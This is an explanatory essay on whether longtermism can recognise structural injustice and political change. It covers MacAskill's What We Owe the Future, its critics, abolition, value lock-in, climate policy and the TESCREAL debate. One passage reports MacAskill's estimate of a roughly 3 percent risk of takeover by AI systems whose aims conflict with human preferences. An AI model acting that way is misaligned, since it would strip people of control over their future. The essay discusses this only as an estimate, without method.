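# Can longtermism take account of structural injustice and political change?

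## What does longtermism say about moral and political change?

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Its advocates consider the next thousands or millions of years, whereas governments plan in decades. The view grew out of effective altruism, a movement to find and carry out the best ways to help others, which the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded in the early 2010s. Effective altruists first concentrated on global poverty and animals in factory farms. Some later concluded that the most is at stake for people not yet born, and MacAskill made that case to general readers in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Critics have replied that a doctrine designed for comparing possible futures is poorly suited to identifying present injustice or supporting the movements that fight it.

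Weak longtermism holds that the far future is one priority among several, while strong longtermism holds that it is the key priority. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley define the strong form as the claim that, in many situations, the most important feature of what we do is its effect on the long-run future. MacAskill said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, that he feels very confident in the weak form and is less happy to defend the strong one in public.

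Much longtermist reasoning comes from consequentialism, the moral theory that the right action is the one with the best outcome. Nobody can know outcomes so far ahead, so longtermists compare expected values, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In MacAskill's example, humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving for 500 million years, until the Earth stops being habitable. Even if the other 90 percent adds nothing, humanity's life expectancy is 0.1 × 500 million, or 50 million years. A modest chance of an enormous future can therefore make up most of the expected value. This is why longtermists are concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

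The critics' main concept, structural injustice, comes from political philosophy. It means injustice that social rules, practices and power relations produce, and not only individual wrongdoers. Iris Marion Young gave the best-known account of it in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), where she describes social processes that put a large group of people under systematic threat of domination or deprivation while widening the options of others. Her example is Sandy, a single mother who must leave her flat when a developer buys the building. Rents near her job are too high, so she buys a car to live further out, and then she cannot afford the deposit on the flat she finds. She faces homelessness even though the landlords and agents she dealt with obeyed the law, so there is no culprit to punish.

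### Three premises and two ways to help

MacAskill bases his case for longtermism on three premises: future people count, there could be a great many of them, and we can make their lives go better. If humanity lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species does, and its population stays at its present size, 80 trillion people are still to come, ten thousand for each person alive now. He grants that special ties and debts of reciprocity can give living people extra weight. Plant (2023), in a review titled *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, objects that these premises do not show that helping future people is a key moral priority. Philosophers also count, there could be many of them, and we can improve their lives, yet nobody infers the same about helping philosophers. Longtermism needs a further argument to show how the far future ranks against other claims, including claims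 of present injustice.

MacAskill also presents longtermism as an extension of the ideals behind the movements for civil rights and women's suffrage, since future people cannot vote, lobby or march. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2023) calls this suggestion farcical because environmental and anti-racist movements have been fighting for a livable future all along. She is a little unfair to MacAskill on whether concern for future people is new, because he calls it common sense and cites the Iroquois Confederacy's old rule of keeping the coming generations in view.

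The comparison is also weaker because suffragists and civil rights marchers demanded power for themselves, which future people can't do. Someone has to act for them, so MacAskill describes the living as trustees. The political philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that MacAskill never explains what gives him and his fellow longtermists the authority to legislate for the future.

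A trustee of this kind can secure survival, by lowering the risk of extinction or of a collapse without recovery, or change civilisation's course so that life goes better for as long as it lasts. In the online *End Notes* to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill roughly estimates the risk that civilisation ends this century at between 0.1 and 1 percent, plus about 3 percent for a takeover by AI systems whose aims conflict with human preferences. He also guesses that the future we should expect, if we survive, has less than 1 percent of the value of the best one we could feasibly reach. If that best future is worth 100 points, survival secures less than 1 point in expectation, while moving from the expected future to the best one would add more than 99.

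So by his own figures, making civilisation better would achieve far more than making it last longer, although he admits that it is often less clear how to make it better. Political reform ought to rank high on such a view. Yet in another end note he lists changes to political institutions among the subjects that seem important for the long term and would have to be included in a full discussion.

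### Abolition as the model of moral change

The book develops a theory of moral change at length, with the abolition of slavery as its main example. MacAskill scores a historical change on three factors and multiplies the scores. Significance is how much better or worse the change makes the world while it lasts, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is how far it depended on what particular people did rather than being likely to happen anyway. Nobody doubts that abolition was significant, and the debate is over how contingent it was.

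Slavery was widespread in early agricultural civilisations, and Aristotle and Kant both defended it in some form. MacAskill reasons that because enslaved people resisted throughout, resistance alone cannot explain why a campaign against slavery succeeded in Britain in the early 1800s and in no earlier slave society. Following the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, he finds it surprising that people who benefited from slavery turned against it, and he attributes this partly to the Quakers. Converts to Quakerism petitioned against slavery at Germantown, near Philadelphia, in 1688. Benjamin Lay, who had seen plantation slavery while keeping a shop in Barbados, spent years shaming slave-owning Quakers with theatrical protests. Later Quakers such as Anthony Benezet took the case against slavery beyond their own circle, and British campaigners turned it into a mass movement. In 1814, when the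 foreign secretary seemed ready to let France resume the slave trade, they collected about 750,000 signatures in little more than a month, from roughly one adult in eight.

The main rival explanation is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up the slave trade once its interests had moved away from the West Indian plantations. MacAskill replies that abolition was expensive, in a passage that the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) quotes at length in his *Book Review* of What We Owe the Future. Sugar prices rose by about half after abolition. The government paid slave owners £20 million, 40 percent of the Treasury's annual spending. Enforcing the ban on the trade cost almost 2 percent of national income a year between 1807 and 1867. A country acting only in its economic interest would hardly have done this. MacAskill spells out his conclusion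 in the end notes. If history were rerun a hundred times, he thinks it more likely than not that between ten and ninety of the reruns would reach today's level of technology with at least 1 percent of humanity still enslaved.

That is a very wide range, and Plant doubts that abolition depended heavily on the early abolitionists. In other rights movements, many people had the same ideas at around the same time, so without the early abolitionists, abolition might have been delayed by only decades. Even a 300-year delay would be short on the book's million-year timescale. Alexander accepts that the campaigners hastened the end of slavery but is unsure whether they did more.

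Schliesser objects that MacAskill praises Lay for pages but never names Toussaint Louverture and Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who led the Haitian Revolution, or John Brown and Abraham Lincoln. He writes that MacAskill credits the end of slavery to moral change rather than to revolution, war and the buying-off of slave owners. This criticism is partly overstated. MacAskill does report the payment to the owners, as evidence of what abolition cost. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, MacAskill also says that a full account would cover countless acts of resistance by enslaved people, along with the work of Frederick Douglass, Sojourner Truth and Harriet Tubman, and that he is picking out only the part that is hard to explain. In his end notes, he credits the Haitian Revolution and the uprisings in Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica in 1831 with important roles in British abolition.

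But those notes also support Schliesser's case. To show that abolition could have failed, MacAskill cites Brown, who imagines an empire that had kept its American colonies and so faced southern and Caribbean planters lobbying together. He also cites the historian Michael Taylor, who attributes the 1833 abolition act to the collapse of the Tories, the reform of Parliament, steady pressure from anti-slavery societies, and violent resistance by the enslaved. These causes are mostly political. The best evidence that abolition was contingent also shows that wars, parliaments and revolts helped decide it, along with moral conviction. MacAskill's advice that readers aspire to be moral eccentrics like Lay draws on only part of that evidence.

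MacAskill partly answers this with cases in which rulers acted against slavery for political reasons. The Chinese usurper Wang Mang abolished it in AD 17 to weaken the landowning families. Sixteen centuries later, the early Qing state registered more than two million slaves, so in China, at least, a decree that nobody believed in did not last.

In *What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, Kent and Lazarus argue that the enslaved also appear only in passing in MacAskill's account. Their main charge, though, is that he separates abolition from capitalism and politics. By their count, the word "capitalism" occurs in his book only in the title of Williams's work. MacAskill relies on the historian Marcus Rediker's biography for Lay's life, but Rediker presents Lay's opposition to slavery as part of a wider rejection of the values of the marketplace. MacAskill describes Lay's protests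 without this wider rejection. This is their strongest point, since it rests on the source MacAskill himself treats as his authority.

They also object that MacAskill counts the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn among Williams's opponents, although Blackburn called his own findings consistent with a strong version of the Williams thesis. This objection is weaker because Williams argued both that profits from slavery helped finance Britain's industrial revolution and that economic decline explains abolition. MacAskill disputes the second claim, which a historian can reject while accepting the first.

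For anyone concerned with structural injustice, slavery's lasting effects matter as much as what ended it. An earlier draft of the book discussed research by economists on the long-term harms of slavery. After other scholars criticised the methods of that field, MacAskill commissioned a review of some key papers, lost confidence in the findings and cut the passage, which he mentions only in the end notes. He does follow forced labour into American prisons, where the federal work programme lists typical pay of $0.23 to $1.15 an hour. Nothing in his framework, then, rules out counting inherited harm.

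### Lock-in and political experiment

Values can change for the better, but they can also become fixed through value lock-in, an event after which one set of values holds for a very long time. MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which anyone can shape until it cools. His example of lock-in is ancient China, where Confucians, Mohists, Legalists and Daoists competed for centuries until Confucianism won the favour of the Han emperors and, much later, became orthodoxy.

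If any set of values becomes locked in, he expects artificial intelligence to be the cause. Software does not age, and people can copy it exactly, so a group that built its own goals into very capable systems could make those goals outlast every human ruler. If one set of values also came to prevail worldwide, no rival would be left to push it towards change. He puts the chance of some lock-in this century above 10 percent. In the end notes he says he worries more about the lock-in of bad human values than about a takeover by misaligned AI, and this worry is about power at least as much as ideas.

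MacAskill's remedy is to keep many options open for as long as possible, through free debate, cultural diversity and political experiment. He distrusts world government because it could close those options off. One experiment he favours is the charter city, which runs under its own laws inside a larger state, and he cites with approval the special economic zones that Deng Xiaoping set up in China. Schliesser notes that this is the only political experiment the book praises, and that MacAskill does not mention the massacre at Tiananmen Square. The example is also awkward because a one-party government chose the rules, and the people who lived under them had no vote on whether the trial should continue.

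Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, argues that although MacAskill mentions the design of institutions, it plays no part in his argument, which rests almost entirely on technology. The Hundred Schools of Thought flourished during the Warring States period, when no empire could impose a single doctrine, and most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting lock-in follow from conquest. Someone who fears lock-in should therefore ask which institutions prevent empire and keep disagreement alive. MacAskill's motto for reformers, "Revolutionary beliefs; cooperative behaviour", gives little help with that question, because would-be conquerors rarely cooperate with efforts to restrain them.

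### Climate policy and "systemic change"

Taking the cooperative approach to climate change means dealing with an industry that has a great deal to lose. MacAskill calls the move to clean energy a proof of concept for longtermism because it pays off now as well as later. Air pollution from fossil fuels kills about 3.6 million people a year. *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (Schliesser, 2022) reproduces a passage in which he writes that warming of seven to ten degrees would do enormous harm to poor farming countries in the tropics, which have contributed least to the problem, and calls this a "colossal injustice". In the next sentence, he turns to whether such warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. Crary objects that he treats the injustice as a future possibility, when people are already dying and losing their homes, and that he then sets aside the question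 of how to respond.

Crary also objects to the remedies longtermists discuss for climate change. MacAskill and Ord consider low-carbon technology, geoengineering and international schemes to cut emissions, all of which governments and firms could pursue within existing economic arrangements. MacAskill mentions youth activism once, as a way to raise support for climate pledges. Crary attributes such omissions to the detached standpoint from which longtermists compare outcomes, but her criticism of their climate proposals can hold without that explanation.

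Late in the book, MacAskill does call for "systemic change". He writes that solving climate change takes more than personal decisions about consumption, and that companies like Shell have to go out of business. Crary quotes the passage but dismisses it as empty rhetoric, because MacAskill then tells readers to donate to effective non-profits and sends them to his earlier guide to giving, *Doing Good Better*. She regards that guide as a conservative manifesto with no serious treatment of global heating.

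That is a fair complaint about the guide, but it isn't decisive, because donations can pay for campaigns and lawsuits that change the rules for a whole industry. MacAskill and Crary also seem to mean different things by "the system". MacAskill's example concerns how the world produces its energy, while Crary means the economic order that made fossil fuels so profitable and the values that sustain it. If Shell closed and was replaced by a solar company with the same shareholders, which bought its minerals from poor countries on the same terms as before, energy production would change as in MacAskill's example, but the economic order Crary wants to change would remain.

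## Can longtermism's way of comparing outcomes recognise structural injustice?

Crary's complaint that longtermists would leave the economic order alone restates an objection to effective altruism that predates longtermism. Critics charged that effective altruism relieves symptoms and neglects the institutions that cause them. This institutional critique became prominent in 2015, when the movement was best known for recommending malaria nets and deworming pills. Most defenders have answered that effective altruists will support political reform whenever the evidence favours it. Crary thinks this answer fails because people who judge outcomes as longtermists do cannot recognise the evidence that matters.

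### The institutional critique and its replies

In July 2015 the *Boston Review* ran a forum on effective altruism, which opened with an essay by Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher whose work inspired the movement. Utilitarians are consequentialists who measure outcomes by wellbeing. Four respondents, among them the economists Angus Deaton and Daron Acemoglu, suggested that effective altruists would neglect the large reforms that treat the causes of poverty. Singer replied that although nobody can test such reforms in randomised trials, effective altruists could still estimate a reform's chance of success, and would work for it if its expected value were higher than that of smaller projects. He added that people sometimes do not know the root causes of poverty or cannot change them, and that treating the symptoms is then the best they can do.

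Two months later the philosopher Amia Srinivasan reviewed MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* in the *London Review of Books*. Her review, *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, accepted much of Singer's answer. She granted that effective altruism could in principle favour an anti-capitalist revolution, and that it could count justice or self-determination as well as health. But she doubted that anyone could calculate the expected value of a revolution. MacAskill had worked out that running for Parliament had an expected value of £8 million for one Oxford student, starting from the fact that about one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had become MPs. Would-be revolutionaries have no such track record, and the calculation would need a value for an "unrecognisably different world". Srinivasan argued that when the figures are that uncertain, people fall back on common sense and the method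 contributes little.

In *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, Brian Berkey (2017) examines each version of the critique and finds none that is both plausible and inconsistent with the movement's core commitments. He argues that effective altruists ought to spend most of their time and money on institutional reform if the evidence favours it. He notes that they already support work on existential risk, which has a low chance of success and an enormous payoff, so they can't dismiss reform for having the same profile.

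He also points out that global reform is slow, and many of the people it helps will not be today's poor. A donor who funds the fight for just institutions instead of malaria nets therefore passes over people who need help now to help people later. In this respect, the institutional critics are closer to longtermists than either side tends to admit.

A recent defence, Freiman's *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* (2025), adapts Singer's case of a child drowning in a pond. Hundreds of children are drowning in a lake while the community builds a fence around it. The fence will have either too few builders or more than enough, so one more builder makes no difference, whereas one more lifeguard saves several children. Freiman concludes that volunteers should spend all their hours as lifeguards, and that donors should likewise prefer effective charities to political causes in which their contribution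 changes nothing.

The conclusion depends on knowing beforehand that the extra builder is useless. In a real campaign, nobody knows whether the effort will fall just short without one more person, and a small chance of making the difference has some expected value. The lake argument would also count against longtermists' own efforts, since almost any single contribution to preventing extinction will turn out to have changed nothing.

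Effective altruists accept long odds on extinction but have been slower to accept them on politics. Gabriel and McElwee, in *Effective altruism, global poverty, and systemic change* (2019), suggest that this is because the movement prefers to stay politically neutral. The philosopher Antonin Broi offers a different explanation in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* (2019). Effective altruists usually assume diminishing returns, meaning that the first money spent on a problem does more good than later money, so they look for neglected problems and take the cheapest opportunities first. Broi argues that this habit could lead them to overlook reforms that achieve nothing until enough people back them.

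Broi illustrates this with two donors. If both fund an ordinary charity, they do 1 unit of good. If one funds the charity while the other backs a reform too large for a single donor, they do 0.6. If both back the reform, they do 2. Donors who always begin with the cheapest opportunity will both fund the charity and do 1 unit of good instead of 2. Broi admits that uncontroversial examples of such reforms are hard to find, partly because nobody knows in advance how much support is enough.

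Animal charities provide some evidence of this neglect. Crary, in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021), looked at the groups that Animal Charity Evaluators, a ratings organisation within the movement, recommended for 2019. Of the eight that dealt with farmed animals, six worked mainly on improving conditions within industrial farming and two on replacing it. The evaluator said it was more confident in its estimates of short-term welfare gains. But Broi notes that the same organisation listed legal and legislative work as a high priority. The ratings are what one would expect from a preference for measurable results, but they don't show that the preference was mistaken.

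### Crary's argument about method

Gabriel, McElwee and Broi all describe faults that effective altruists could correct without giving up their principles. Crary's 2021 article argues that the principles themselves are at fault, and in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* she extends the argument to longtermism. It has four premises:

1. Longtermists judge wellbeing from a detached standpoint, which the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe.
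2. Nobody can adequately grasp a structural wrong without knowing the history and social function of the mechanisms that reproduce it.
3. Detached judgment leaves out this history and function, so it misses the wrong.
4. Better metrics cannot repair the fault, because longtermists would still enter the results into the same detached comparison.

She concludes that longtermists can neither identify systematic injustice nor work out how to remedy it. In an invented example, two villages are equally poor and get the same score on a survey of income and health. Forty years ago, a company seized one village's farmland with the government's help, while drought ruined the other village. The villagers who lost their land are protesting about a theft that nobody has put right, but the survey doesn't record the theft.

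The first premise seems open to an easy reply, because longtermism does not require consequentialism. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, argues that people can try to do as much good as possible while refusing to harm anyone as a means. They can also give extra weight to people who already exist. Even someone who sees no value in creating additional happy lives has reason to prevent a future full of suffering. A longtermist who accepts such limits can answer Crary's charge that the arithmetic would justify almost any means, including the deaths of millions.

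The limits do not refute Crary's first premise, however. She sets aside whether effective altruists must be consequentialists, because she is criticising the idea that anyone can rank acts by the good they do without taking up a particular point of view. A longtermist who rules out some acts as wrong still ranks the rest in this way.

History matters in the case of the villages, as the second premise requires. It distinguishes a theft from a drought, and we need it to work out who owes what to whom. But anyone can learn that history from a land register or by talking to the villagers, and Crary means more than knowing the history when she writes of grasping a wrong. She draws on Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, who worked at Oxford during and after the Second World War and made room for the view that values are real features of the world that a neutral observer cannot detect.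 She also appeals to feminist and anti-racist writers who found that their societies looked free and equal only from the position of an elite. On this view, an outsider could know every fact about the land seizure and still fail to understand what was wrong with it.

In his *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, a collection of critical essays on effective altruism that Crary co-edited, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends the weaker claim that people from an affected community often know what will work there. For example, campaigns for meat substitutes are likely to fail in poor neighbourhoods where the substitutes cost too much and few supermarkets sell them. Pettigrew rejects the stronger suggestion that such knowledge makes other evidence less necessary, because the causes of social problems are hard to identify even for the people they harm. Crary can accept this objection,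 since her argument requires the perspective of the people harmed to be necessary for understanding an injustice but allows that statistics are necessary too.

Her third premise is weaker because it conflates learning about a situation with weighing what to do about it. A longtermist could study the land seizure, listen to the villagers and only then compare the options impartially. MacAskill's work on abolition follows this order, even if critics find his history thin. Crary would answer that the comparison leaves out what the study revealed. The villagers regard the return of their land as something owed to them, but a ranking by wellbeing counts it as a benefit of a certain size, which a new well in the other village might match.

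A longtermist might try to avoid this by counting justice as a value in its own right. Singer and the philosopher Jeff Sebo have proposed something similar for effective altruism, which they say can use history, sociology and political theory to assess social movements. Crary replies with the fourth premise, that the results would still go into one overall judgment of what does the most good. She also argues that movements try to change a society's norms, and that it is confused to judge such attempts by their causal effects.

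That is too strong. Causal effects can be part of the standard for judging a movement without being all of it. The campaign for women's suffrage changed what people counted as a fair election, but suffragists still had to ask whether petitioning or breaking windows would win the vote sooner.

Crary (2024) made a more defensible claim in a debate on *Open to Debate*, saying that effective altruists "lack the resources" to dismiss justice movements as ineffective. If they cannot estimate what a movement achieves, they have no grounds for giving it a low score.

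In an April 2026 talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) restated her argument about method, saying that many injustices are "invisible apart from the history of the targeted structures" and so out of reach for people who rely on abstract methods. Her claim is more plausible because it covers only "many" injustices, since some, such as a law that bars one group from voting, are obvious without much history. She also called for protecting university humanities departments, where scholars develop the historical and cultural understanding needed to see the others. If students can acquire that understanding there, so can longtermists. They may still be unable to use it in a single ranking of outcomes, and her case now depends mostly on that claim.

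### Does following the evidence answer her?

Chappell thinks the whole dispute rests on a confusion. He quotes an essay in which Crary and her co-editors, Carol Adams and Lori Gruen, say that effective altruists cannot address "historically sedimented structural injustices" because their metrics cannot quantify them. Chappell objects that they never explain why. He says any estimate of the harms of racism would be rough, but so is any estimate of the value of humanity's whole future, which effective altruists still attempt. Someone who believes that civil rights activism greatly improved society could use its record as evidence for similar activism today. This is a good reply, and it implies that longtermists who are willing to put a value on the next million years can hardly justify leaving out racism on the grounds that it is hard to measure.

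He then poses a dilemma for anyone who says that effective altruism cannot recognise the need for systemic change. If the critic's total evidence shows that working for such change is a better bet than safer alternatives, effective altruist principles endorse the work. If it doesn't, the critic has no basis for preferring the work.

The dilemma defeats the claim that effective altruist principles forbid radical politics. It has less force against Crary, who doubts that people using the method would find the relevant evidence. Suppose an evaluator has only the survey of the two villages. The survey favours neither, so the evaluator can follow the evidence and never learn of the theft. Chappell would say that the evaluator should have looked further, and he insists that any kind of evidence counts. But equal scores give the evaluator no reason to check the land register.

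Singer's reply in the 2015 forum has the same limitation. He wrote that evidence for a better strategy could never refute effective altruism, because effective altruists would adopt that strategy. The blogger Ben Kuhn calls this move "the slippery utilitarian". It protects the principle from any evidence about what works, so it cannot reassure someone who worries that the movement will miss some of that evidence.

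If Crary knows from history that justice movements deserve support, she can show that history to effective altruists, and Chappell's first option applies. If nobody who compares outcomes could understand that history, she cannot expect to persuade them. Her best response is to reject Chappell's second option. Someone may have good reason to support the evicted villagers even if another project would do more good, because the villagers have a claim to their land.

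Chappell suggests that people could first meet their special obligations of justice and then do as much good as they can with what remains, as long as those obligations are limited. That condition may be hard to meet when the injustice is structural. In Young's account, ordinary participants in a housing market help to produce homelessness without breaking any rule. People in rich countries take part in many markets, so their obligations might leave little time or money for anything else.

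### A reform and an extinction risk compared

Pettigrew takes a position between the two sides. Longtermists and revolutionaries both recommend projects that slightly raise a very small chance of an enormously good future. Both a revolution and a long future can also go terribly wrong. The two cases therefore have the same form, and the choice between them depends on the probabilities. He doubts that there is a single correct probability given the evidence, and he thinks reformers and revolutionaries have both responded rationally to what is known.

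An invented example shows how much can depend on one such number. Suppose that 10<sup>14</sup> people will live in the future if humanity survives, which is close to MacAskill's 80 trillion. A donor can pay for a project that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million, or for a campaign with a one in 1,000 chance of winning a political reform. If the reform lasted, it would improve every future life by a tenth of the value of a whole life. For simplicity, the example gives no value to a reform that does not last.

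| Option | Calculation | Expected gain, in lives |
|---|---|---|
| Cut extinction risk | 10<sup>14</sup> × 1/1,000,000 | 10<sup>8</sup> |
| Reform with a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting | 10<sup>14</sup> × 1/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 | 10<sup>6</sup> |
| Reform with a 1 in 10 chance of lasting | 10<sup>14</sup> × 1/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 | 10<sup>9</sup> |

Cutting the risk does a hundred times as much good as the reform on the pessimistic estimate, but the reform does ten times as much good as cutting the risk on the optimistic one. They do equal good when the reform has a one in 100 chance of lasting. The ranking can therefore reverse without any change in moral views.

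Estimating that chance requires knowing how long past reforms survived, who tried to undo them and what stopped them. This is knowledge about the history and function of institutions, which Crary says the method leaves out. A longtermist who ignored it could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Pettigrew suggests another source of evidence, the communes and other small experiments in which radicals have tried out their ideas. The method can only compare futures that someone has imagined, and he also thinks effective altruists should take more of theirs from liberation movements, because they now rely heavily on science fiction and a few prominent voices.

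Crary would reject the exercise even if its history were better. Counting an injustice as a tenth of a life reduces it to an amount of missing wellbeing, so returning stolen land counts the same as any equally large gift to anyone. She would also not accept 10<sup>14</sup> people as a reason, because she thinks the question of whether adding happy people makes the world better has no coherent answer in the abstract. Crary (2026) applied this view to AI in *This House Believes that Modern Philanthropy is a Tool for Reputation Laundering*, telling the Oxford Union that huge numbers of imagined posthumans are no argument for building machines with human-level general intelligence.

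The bottom row of the table would not win Crary over either. It favours the reform only while the reform seems likely enough to last. If the estimated chance fell to one in 1,000, the same donor would drop the campaign, although the people it was meant to help would have the same claim as before. This is a serious objection to deciding by the calculation alone. But an organiser who can fight for only one village's land has to choose between villages, and will want to know which fight can be won. Crary's own account, on which right action is a just response to the circumstances, offers that organiser very little guidance.

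## Does longtermism serve the interests of the wealthy and powerful?

Someone has to estimate how likely a reform is to last, and whoever funds that work has some say in which futures get considered. Much of the money for longtermist research has come from a few very rich people, most of whom made their fortunes in technology or cryptocurrency. Crary calls longtermism an ideology, which in critical theory means a set of ideas that helps keep an unjust social order in place, whatever its believers intend. Other critics say that longtermist reasoning could justify atrocities, or that the movement descends from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. These charges need different kinds of evidence, and any one of them could be true even if the others are false.

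### Could longtermism justify atrocities?

The philosopher Émile Torres spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, a 2021 essay in *Current Affairs*, Torres argues that a future of astronomical value makes every present disaster look small. Torres starts from a calculation by Greaves and MacAskill. If 10<sup>14</sup> people will live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point saves 10<sup>14</sup> × 10<sup>-8</sup> lives in expectation, or one million. Torres imagines the two philosophers choosing between a button that saves a million living people and one that makes this tiny cut in risk, and argues that, by their own reasoning, they would have no reason to prefer either.

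Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "existential risk" and founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote that even the worst wars and plagues so far are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres concludes that longtermists have given themselves an excuse to play down future atrocities, and asks what actions they could rule out if the goal is paradise.

The mathematician Olle Häggström illustrated this fear in *Here Be Dragons* (2016). In his example, a US president learns that somebody in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one in a million chance of wiping out humanity, but nobody knows who the person is or where in Germany to find them. With 10<sup>14</sup> future lives at stake, the expected loss is 100 million lives, which is more than the population of Germany. A president who relied only on this calculation would launch a nuclear attack on the whole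 country. Häggström supports longtermism and meant the story as a warning against acting on such calculations.

Longtermists have replied that Torres quotes selectively. Bostrom did write that reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four, but his sentence begins "For standard utilitarians". He also called a collapse of civilisation that humanity survives "a small misstep for mankind", but added in the next sentence that perhaps we should view both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad. Torres answers that the target is the view, not Bostrom, and that these qualifications do not affect how Bostrom sets priorities. Both sides have a point, because the missing words change the tone considerably but not the ranking.

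A better reply is that longtermists can adopt the limits Chappell describes, such as refusing to harm anyone as a means. Many longtermists also consider a theory defective if it tells people to chase tiny chances of enormous benefits, and they have written at length about how to fix this. Torres responds that a theory is already flawed if it recommends something monstrous in principle and only practical considerations count against doing it. This objection works against someone whose only reason for sparing Germany is that the attack might backfire, but not against a longtermist who thinks killing innocent people is wrong in itself.

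Torres has a stronger case about neglect, however, because a rule against killing does not forbid it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded much research on existential risk, said in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario", in which warming feeds on itself. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at one in 1,000, compared with one in ten for AI. As the *Current Affairs* essay points out, people in the Maldives and Bangladesh stand to lose their homes long before warming threatens the human species.

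Brennan replies in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that this is mostly a disagreement about facts. Brennan argues that a one in 1,000 chance of losing the entire future would justify drastic action on the climate, and that longtermists rank climate change lower only because they think other dangers are greater. That is true of Ord's ranking, but the disagreement is also about values. If everyone agreed that warming would kill 100 million people without affecting humanity's long-term survival, Torres would still call it one of the most urgent problems in the world, and a strong longtermist would not.

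### Seven movements and a common ancestor

In 2024 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published a paper in the journal *First Monday* about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual task. They argue that the race is driven by seven overlapping movements, which they treat as one bundle under the acronym TESCREAL.

| Movement | Central idea |
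|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance human bodies and minds radically |
| Extropianism | An early organised form of transhumanism, prominent in the 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | Machines will improve themselves until they far exceed human intelligence |
| Cosmism | Our descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason and decide better |
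| Effective altruism | People should find and carry out the best ways to help others |
| Longtermism | Improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority |

Jaiswal (2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* and explains how they connect the list to two waves of eugenics. Francis Galton started the first in the nineteenth century, and its supporters wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and those they considered unfit to have fewer. The second began in the 1990s, after genetic engineering had raised the prospect of changing human traits within a single generation. Transhumanism links the two, because first-wave eugenicists developed it. The biologist Julian Huxley, an open supporter of eugenics, popularised the word in a 1957 essay.

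The rest of the evidence concerns people and attitudes. Bostrom is the main example in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation between Torres and Gebru. He took part in the extropian movement, defined existential risk in transhumanist terms in his first paper on it, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres adds that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and intelligence. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a mid-1990s email that, as *The toxic ideology of longtermism* notes, was explicitly anti-Black.

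Ben Goertzel, a cosmist who gave AGI its name, is part of the link to AI. Gebru said she had expected the connection with eugenics to be roundabout, until she read Goertzel and found that he wanted AGI in order to create posthumans. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, gives the paper's conclusion that old prejudices survive in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety to evade accountability. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system that its makers intend for every purpose. They also say that talk of extinction lets a company present itself as humanity's guardian while its products harm workers and users.

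Those complaints about AI companies could be right even if the movement had no connection to Galton, and the connection itself proves little. Galton also introduced correlation and regression, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in algorithms, and nobody supposes that this commits them to his politics. A movement's origins can justify suspicion, but critics still have to check that suspicion against what its members now believe.

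The beliefs in the bundle are only loosely connected. Brennan compares its members to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree about nearly everything, since both want elections and equal laws. Gebru and Torres include both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop because he expects it to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cause deaths. A longtermist could also hope for a billion years of ordinary human life on Earth. The shared offices and donors help explain why the same ideas keep turning up in AI companies, but they do not show that longtermists rank human beings by their quality, which is what made eugenics so objectionable.

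### Beckstead on rich and poor countries

A longtermist argument that ranked people would be much better evidence than longtermism's intellectual ancestry, and critics have found one that comes close. It is in Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Beckstead, who later oversaw large grants to the Future of Humanity Institute, reasoned that richer countries produce more innovation and have more productive workers, so saving a life there may do more for later generations. He found it plausible that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country.

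Torres says that this supports white supremacy, in a sense of the term that covers systems as well as personal hatred. Many countries are poor partly because of colonial rule and exploitation, and the argument uses their poverty as a reason to help the countries that benefited. Torres adds that Greaves has explicitly endorsed the same view, but the quotation from her doesn't show this. She said that sending money to the global poor does a lot of good and that something else might do even more, but she did not compare the lives of rich and poor people.

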